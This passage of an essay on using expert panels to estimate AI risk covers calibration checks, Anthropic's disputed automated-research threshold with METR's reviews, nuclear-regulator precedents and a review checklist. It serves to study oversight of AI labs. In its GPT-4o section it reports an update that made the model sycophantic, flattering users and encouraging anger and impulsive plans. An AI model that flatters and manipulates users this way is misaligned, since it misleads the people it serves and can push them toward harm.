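To use a competitor's model, a lab would have to send it confidential test results. The lab can avoid this by running open-weight models, which anyone can download, on its own computers. In Lorenz and Fritz's benchmark tests, the open-weight models GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 predicted about as well as GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1. Both open-weight models came out after the benchmarks, so their training data may have included some of the answers. A lab could still use them to get a second opinion from a model it had not trained.

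### Checks that need no outcomes

The simplest check is whether a panel gives similar answers to equivalent questions. Murray and colleagues gave their simulated experts results from two hacking benchmarks for the same AI systems, and the estimated effects on risk were within 3.6 percentage points of each other. A large gap would have counted against the panel more than this small one counts in its favor, because a panel can make the same mistake on both benchmarks.

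A panel's estimates should also move in the right direction when the evidence changes. For some factors, SaferAI's simulated experts expected an AI that could solve a harder task to help attackers less, although they had been told it could also solve all the easier ones. The human experts' estimates of total risk rose steadily with task difficulty, perhaps partly because they saw all the tasks together and knew the estimates should rise.

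When Lorenz and Fritz added recent measurements to the ice-sheet briefing, the GPT-5.1 panel's medians fell by 11% to 28%. A fall makes sense, because the measurements showed little melting beyond the earlier trend. It is harder to judge how large the fall should have been. That is a question for glaciologists, and Lorenz and Fritz make no claim about it.

Agreement between panels is most informative when they use different sources and could easily have disagreed. Language models are trained on what experts publish, so a match between a model panel and an expert panel may only show that both drew on the same reports. Disagreement is often more useful. The gap over ransoms led Lorenz and Fritz to an ambiguous question, and the gap between Groups A and B revealed a dispute about benchmarks that experiments with real users could help to settle.

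All these checks are better at exposing bad estimates than at confirming good ones. If a panel's estimates of harm were all a tenth of the true value, they could still be consistent, rise with the AI's ability, fall with better safeguards and agree with those of another panel that made the same error. A lab deciding whether a risk is 0.5% or 5% needs to rule out an error of this size.

Reviewers need testing too. Murray and colleagues secretly replaced three of 12 probabilities, and the reasons given for them, with false ones, then sent all 12 to a cybersecurity expert for review. The expert objected to all three. This was a small test, with one reviewer and three planted errors, and it can't reveal mistakes that the reviewer shares with the people who made the estimates. But a lab could easily repeat it at every review, and a reviewer who didn't object to the planted errors couldn't be relied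 on to catch real ones.

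## From the panel's estimate to the lab's decision

A panel can do everything right and still have no effect on what the lab does. Koessler and Schuett recommend that companies set up structures to make the results of risk assessments actually affect decisions. Without them, a leader who lost influence while the panel was estimating can regain it once the estimate is in. The leader can ignore the number, accept it but reinterpret the threshold so that it hasn't been crossed, declare the exercise flawed and commission another, or publish a summary that leaves out the awkward part.

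An executive who can commission more panels may be able to avoid safeguards even if every panellist is honest. Suppose a lab must add safeguards if a panel puts a risk above 10%, and panels differ enough that each has an independent 30% chance of giving a lower estimate. An executive who can call up to three panels, and stop at the first low estimate, avoids the safeguards 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³).

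### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In mid-August 2026 Anthropic published a Risk Report on its models as of 15 July. Anthropic had to consider how much AI was speeding up its own research, because its threshold for automated research depends on whether progress has doubled. In the public version, it acknowledged that AI had sped up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported the same conclusion.

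METR also read a private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

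The public sentence matched Anthropic's best guess, but readers could not tell whether that guess was 1.2 or 1.97. METR (2026) had criticised the February staff survey for a similar lack of detail. Suppose a lab's estimate is 1.97, with a 90% range from 1.5 to 2.6. If the uncertainty is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true figure exceeds two is about 46%. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was probably too high would lower that chance, but it would still be higher than readers would infer from "not yet".

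In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But METR questioned Anthropic's conclusion about its early warning threshold, which triggers further obligations, and thought it plausible that the models had already crossed it.

METR published a second document the same day, about the pace of progress in October. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa reports that the team would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. An index built from many benchmarks gave a factor of 1.9, but the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks.

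METR attributed roughly 80% of the increase to AI, which it called a subjective estimate. On those figures, the pace of progress has gone from 1 to 2, and AI accounts for 0.8 of the difference. A company could then truthfully write either that progress had doubled or that AI had sped it up by a factor of 1.8. Anthropic's public sentence in August was about AI's contribution. However, Cotra (2026) summarises the threshold in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* as being about the overall pace, provided that automation is a plausible cause.

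METR treated informal Slack polls of Anthropic's employees as very loose evidence, and staff opinion played only a small part in its assessment. In October, employees estimated that the best internal model sped up their own work about twelvefold on average. They voted with emoji reactions, which colleagues can ordinarily see as they come in, so the polls did little to prevent copying.

### Observed progress and expected progress

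Anthropic's position changed within days of METR's reviews. In early November, it stated in an amended prospectus for potential shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In a second amendment on 10 November, it announced that it had met it. The reason it gave, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), was "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" rather than what it had observed from current models.

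The system card for Anthropic's newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is dated one day earlier. In it, Anthropic wrote that it didn't consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

But the policy had used the word "expect" since July. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version, concluded on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. A company that puts its pace just below two and sees signs of acceleration has to explain why it doesn't expect to reach two. In August, Anthropic could defensibly have answered that the recent jump might be a one-off. According to Brinsa, it was the newer unreleased models that made a lasting change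 look more plausible. But outsiders couldn't tell whether that was Anthropic's reasoning, and "expect" could mean a probability of 51% or 95%. A panel could have supplied a probability if someone had first decided what probability counted as "expect".

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic told them the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Its Responsible Scaling Officer, Sam McCandlish, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

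The argument is serious, because a lab that publishes how AI speeds up its research may help its competitors speed up too. But it is a better reason to withhold methods than to treat a figure of 1.97 as "not yet". METR recorded Anthropic's reasoning without endorsing it, and noted that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

METR's judgement is fallible too. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration before it saw the data. He also notes that Anthropic's published figures had risen during the autumn, from at least 1.5 in one system card to about 1.7 in a later one.

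Anthropic also reports rewording its thresholds for automated research and for biological and chemical weapons since the previous Risk Report. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds the new research threshold harder to parse but acceptable, and worries that the one for biological weapons covers only one route to them. He expects any frontier lab to modify or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects labs to act as if a model had crossed a threshold when the danger is obvious, whatever the text says.

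These sources don't show that Anthropic changed the wording to avoid a crossing, and it announced one three months later. Still, Mowshowitz has a point about timing. He accepts that labs sometimes have good evidence for relaxing a rule, but he wants them to meet a much higher standard when they relax one in response to a pending event.

### How OpenAI overrode its testers

A lab can also discount expert judgement because nobody has turned it into an estimate. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, so that it flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and described what had gone wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

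OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in a controlled comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no evaluation that tracked sycophancy, so it had to weigh the testers' unease against the favourable results. It released the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

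In OpenAI's account, nobody outranked or silenced the testers. Their feeling was easy to set aside because the other side had measurements. An organiser could have asked each tester privately for the probability that OpenAI would withdraw the update within two weeks because of how it behaved. A median of 20% would have been hard to overlook beside the user statistics, and the company could have scored the forecast against the outcome within days.

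The testers might also have said 2%. They worried mainly about the model's tone and style and had not identified sycophancy as the problem. One bad launch doesn't show that testers' unease is usually right. To learn that, OpenAI would need a record of how often testers were uneasy about updates that turned out fine. It has since committed to letting qualitative signals block a launch even when user comparisons look good, but without that record it can't know how much weight those signals deserve.

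OpenAI has a more formal process for the most dangerous capabilities. Under the April 2025 Preparedness Framework, staff summarise the evidence in a report to the Safety Advisory Group. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, or it can ask for more research. It may also seek opinions from independent specialists. OpenAI promises to document the reports, the group's decision and its reasoning, and to give employees a summary on request, except for highly sensitive details.

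That is a better record than most companies keep of a judgement. But the framework has no step in which members rate the evidence privately before discussing it, and no rule for combining their views. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it treated the system as having High biological capability as a precaution, while acknowledging that it lacked definitive evidence. OpenAI told readers the outcome and the general reason for it, but not whether the advisers were nearly unanimous or almost evenly split.

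### What nuclear regulators did with expert estimates

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has decades of experience using elicited probabilities for events too rare to estimate from past counts. Its study *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), usually called NUREG-1150, estimated the risk from five American nuclear plants. Panels of specialists gave probability distributions for questions that data and computer models could not settle, such as whether a containment building would survive a particular accident.

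Reviewers had criticised how a 1987 draft used experts, so the study team redid that part more formally. The experts first received training in expressing uncertainty as probabilities. They heard the evidence on each question, did their own analyses, and met again to present and discuss them. Interviewers then questioned each expert separately. The analysts combined the experts' distributions with equal weights and fed the results through a model of the whole plant, which produced a distribution of the risk to people nearby. The commission published the experts' distributions and reasoning in supporting volumes.

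The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had chosen the safety goals it would compare the results with before the results existed, so nobody could change the goals to fit them. Under one of these goals, set in 1986, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident for people living near a plant should be no more than 0.1% of their risk from other accidents. For accidents that began inside the plant, the estimates for the five plants were below that level. The goals guided policy but did not bind any single plant.

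Earthquakes led to stricter rules about roles. In the late 1980s, two large studies of seismic hazard at nuclear sites in the eastern United States produced very different average estimates, partly because a single expert on ground shaking pulled one study's average up. The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, or SSHAC, examined the problem in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz and colleagues, 1997). It concluded that many of the main pitfalls were procedural and not technical. Its guidelines, which the commission has since updated, separate jobs that people in an ordinary meeting do all at once:

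| SSHAC role | Task | Possible equivalent in an AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| Resource expert | Explains data without arguing for a conclusion | Engineer who ran the tests |
| Proponent expert | Argues for one interpretation and answers criticism | Researcher who thinks a safeguard will fail |
| Evaluator expert | Weighs all the interpretations, including ones they dislike | Panellist |
| Integrator | Builds the final distribution and answers for it | Outside facilitator or analyst |
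| Peer reviewer | Follows the work from the start and challenges both evidence and procedure | Independent evaluator |

Under this scheme, a head of research can be a forceful proponent without doing harm, because everyone knows that arguing is that person's job and that someone else will weigh the argument. In an ordinary meeting, the same person presents the data, argues for an interpretation of it and announces the conclusion.

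The integrator has more power than a Delphi facilitator. The integrator aims to produce a distribution that represents the centre and full range of defensible interpretations, and may have to judge which ones are defensible. A biased integrator could therefore dominate the result, much as a chief scientist might. SSHAC addresses this by having reviewers present throughout, since a reviewer who arrives at the end can criticise a choice but seldom undo it.

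After the Fukushima accident, the commission tied such estimates to specific action. In March 2012 it required American plants to re-estimate their earthquake hazard, and operators in the western states used the SSHAC procedure. If the new estimate exceeded the earthquake a plant was designed to withstand, the plant did not have to close, but the operator generally had to carry out a further risk evaluation.

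These precedents show that a large organisation can keep estimates, reviews and decisions apart and document all three. They don't prove that elicitation makes estimates of rare disasters accurate, because too few disasters have happened to check. The commission also had the advantage of not profiting from the plants, whereas the lab executives who set the limit benefit from the release.

### Fixing the consequence beforehand

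The most direct safeguard is for the lab to write down, before the panel meets, what it will do at each level of the estimate. The trigger should be a probability, not a best guess. For example, the lab could commit to adding safeguards if the panel's combined probability that progress has doubled exceeds 10%. That rule works whatever the best guess is, whereas a rule to add safeguards if the panel thinks progress has doubled fails when the best guess is 1.97 times.

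The right trigger depends on how bad each mistake would be. If a missed crossing would be nine times as bad as a false alarm, the lab should act when the probability exceeds 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If it would be 99 times as bad, the trigger should be 1%. Choosing this ratio is a value judgement, so the executives and the board should make it. Once they have chosen, they also need to settle the rule for combining the experts' estimates.

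A published trigger also tempts panellists to give whatever estimate would lead to the decision they want. Someone who believes the risk is 8% but wants the safeguards can say 40%, and a colleague who wants the release can say 0.1%. The lab could give the trigger to an outside reviewer and keep it from the panel, but staff may then suspect that management chose it to get the result it wanted. A better way to reduce the temptation is to keep the automatic consequence modest, as the commission did in 2012. An estimate above the trigger could lead to temporary monitoring and a board meeting, leaving the release decision for later.

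The rule should also cover changes to the threshold's definition and repeats of the exercise. A new definition could apply only from the next model onwards. If someone finds a fault in the exercise, the lab can run it again after the outside reviewer confirms the fault, but it should publish or report both results.

Koessler and Schuett would use Delphi to estimate how likely particular events or scenarios are, with experts taking part remotely and anonymously. They call for risk assessments before a company trains a model as well as before release. They cite a survey in which 98% of 51 specialists agreed that companies should assess risks before release, and 94% agreed that they should before training. But they give no specific trigger for using Delphi or any of their other techniques, so a lab has to set its own. If executives choose when to run a panel, they can skip it when they expect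 bad news. A lab could instead commit to running one at fixed points, such as before every training run above a given size.

Koessler and Schuett also advise against relying on any single technique, and the others they recommend can complement Delphi. Scenario analysis, which works forward from the present to possible futures, can identify events to ask experts about. In cross-impact analysis, experts estimate how the probability of one event depends on another, such as whether the theft of a model would make a major cyberattack more likely. A bow tie analysis sets out the causes and consequences of a harm, along with the controls meant to stop it. Companies can then use a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity, to decide which combinations call for action, and the matrix is a natural place to write the triggers.

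### Boards, dissenters and outside reviewers

Executives can filter a panel's result if it reaches the board only through them. The facilitator can prevent this by sending the full distribution of estimates to the board and the executives at the same time. A director who sees that one member said 60% can then ask why.

Executives must be able to overrule a panel, because they answer for the company and may know something the panel didn't. They should do so in writing and state whether they dispute the panel's estimate or accept the risk. For example, an executive might put the risk at 3% rather than the panel's 12%, or might accept the 12% and judge that the model's benefits to defenders justify it. An executive who disputes the estimate should name the evidence and, where possible, an early sign that would show who was right. After several releases, the lab could compare the executives'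 corrections with what happened, to see whether they made the estimates more accurate or only gave executives back their influence over them.

A lab should report dissent in more detail than a sentence saying that views differed. METR disclosed that its own team was not unanimous and gave the range of factors that wouldn't have surprised it, and readers learned more from this than they would have from "twice as fast" alone. A lab's dissenters could write their own paragraph and approve any edits to it. On a small panel the paragraph may identify them, so they should be able to choose between publication and a confidential note to the board.

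In its August report, Anthropic included an unusual second opinion on its misalignment assessment, a review written by its own model, Claude. According to Mowshowitz, the review included the concern that a company that knows what it will measure may end up managing the measurement. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the criticism, but a review by a model it trained is no substitute for dissent from staff or outsiders.

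An outside reviewer can check most of these steps if given more than the report that management has approved. The reviewer needs the raw estimates from both rounds, under code names, with their unedited rationales, as well as every version of the questions and the records of any exercise the lab abandoned.

METR's work in 2026 shows how much the terms matter. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed any part of it, but removed nothing. For its study of acceleration, METR had about eleven weeks of access to internal data and interviews, but the published version left out most of its best evidence. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had used its right to redact, and it published a table of the important evidence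 it could and couldn't discuss. A lab can't entirely avoid this trade-off between access and disclosure, but it can let the reviewer publish a conclusion that nobody at the company may edit.

Someone also has to start the review. Mowshowitz notes with regret that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can request an external review of a Risk Report, had not done so for the August report. If a review happens automatically, nobody has to risk offending the chief executive by asking for it.

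### Delay, leaks, lawsuits and blame

A lab can wait two weeks for a panel before a planned release, but Anthropic's own estimates were rising during the eleven weeks METR took. The lab can apply temporary safeguards while the panel works, so that a strong model isn't left unprotected, and let the outside review follow. Delay also does harm if the model would help defenders find security flaws, which is a reason to reserve the full procedure for judgements that could change a decision.

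Each additional reader makes a leak more likely. The most sensitive material, such as a description of how to get past a safeguard, is usually in the rationales. The board and the reviewer may need that detail, but staff and the public can use the estimates without it. A lab may still object that competitors could infer how well its methods work from a precise figure for its research speed. It could then publish the probability that it has crossed the threshold, which reveals much less.

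Company lawyers may be the strongest opponents. If a lab releases a model after its own panel put the risk of mass harm at 12%, anyone who later sues will want the record of that estimate. Fear of this could lead the lab to use vague wording or to keep the whole exercise under legal privilege, where no outside reviewer can see it. But a dated record of careful work may help a company defend itself, and vagueness carries risks too. Anthropic announced its November determination in a securities filing, and a company that misleads investors in such a filing can face liability. Which consideration weighs more will depend on the country and the case, but a lab should settle the question before the first panel, when no one yet knows whether the numbers will be embarrassing.

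Formal panels can also make it easier for executives to avoid blame. "The experts put it at 2%" sounds like a reason for releasing a model, although the experts only estimated the risk and someone else decided to accept it. SSHAC makes its integrators responsible for the distribution. A lab needs the same rule for its panels, along with a named executive who signs the decision and a separate statement of why the estimated risk is acceptable. If the estimate proves badly wrong, the lab should examine the panel's questions and evidence, but the executive who signed is at fault if the estimate was reasonable and the risk was too high to take.

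These costs are easiest to justify when the stakes are high, informed people disagree, and the answer could change what the lab does. For a minor update that no one expects to come near a threshold, a few private estimates and a short note would be enough.

### A checklist for judging an elicitation

A director, reviewer or journalist can use these questions to assess an exercise a lab has already run. The last column lists answers that should lower confidence in the result.

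| Ask | Look for | Be wary if |
|---|---|---|
| What exactly did the panel estimate? | An event, a date, stated safeguards and a numerical scale | The panel voted on whether to release |
| Who wrote the questions? | A check by someone outside the chain of command | The form reveals the answer the company expects |
| Who chose the panel? | Selection rules that predate the names, several fields, some outsiders | One executive picked everyone |
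| What evidence did panellists have? | The same briefing for all, with time to use the model | Managers filtered the briefing |
| Did people answer privately first? | First estimates from before any discussion | A leader spoke, or a running tally was visible |
| From whom were names hidden? | Protection from managers as well as colleagues | "Anonymous" has no definition |
| What happened between rounds? | Reasons from everyone, and follow-up on the same terms for all | Organisers contacted only people with unwelcome answers |
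| Why did people change their minds? | New facts or corrected misreadings | The range narrowed and nobody can explain why |
| How did the analyst combine the answers? | A rule and a limit with a date before the first estimate | The report gives one figure and no spread |
| Has anyone tested the panel's accuracy? | Scores on similar questions with known answers | The evidence of accuracy is that the panel agreed |
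| Were there other rounds or other wordings? | A complete list, with every result | Only the last exercise appears |
| What did the estimate trigger? | A consequence written down beforehand | The threshold changed after the result |
| Who departed from the estimate, and why? | A signed reason that separates the size of the risk from its acceptability | Executives cite the panel as having made the decision |
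| What did the board and the reviewer see? | The full distribution, the dissents and the raw answers | They saw a summary that management wrote |
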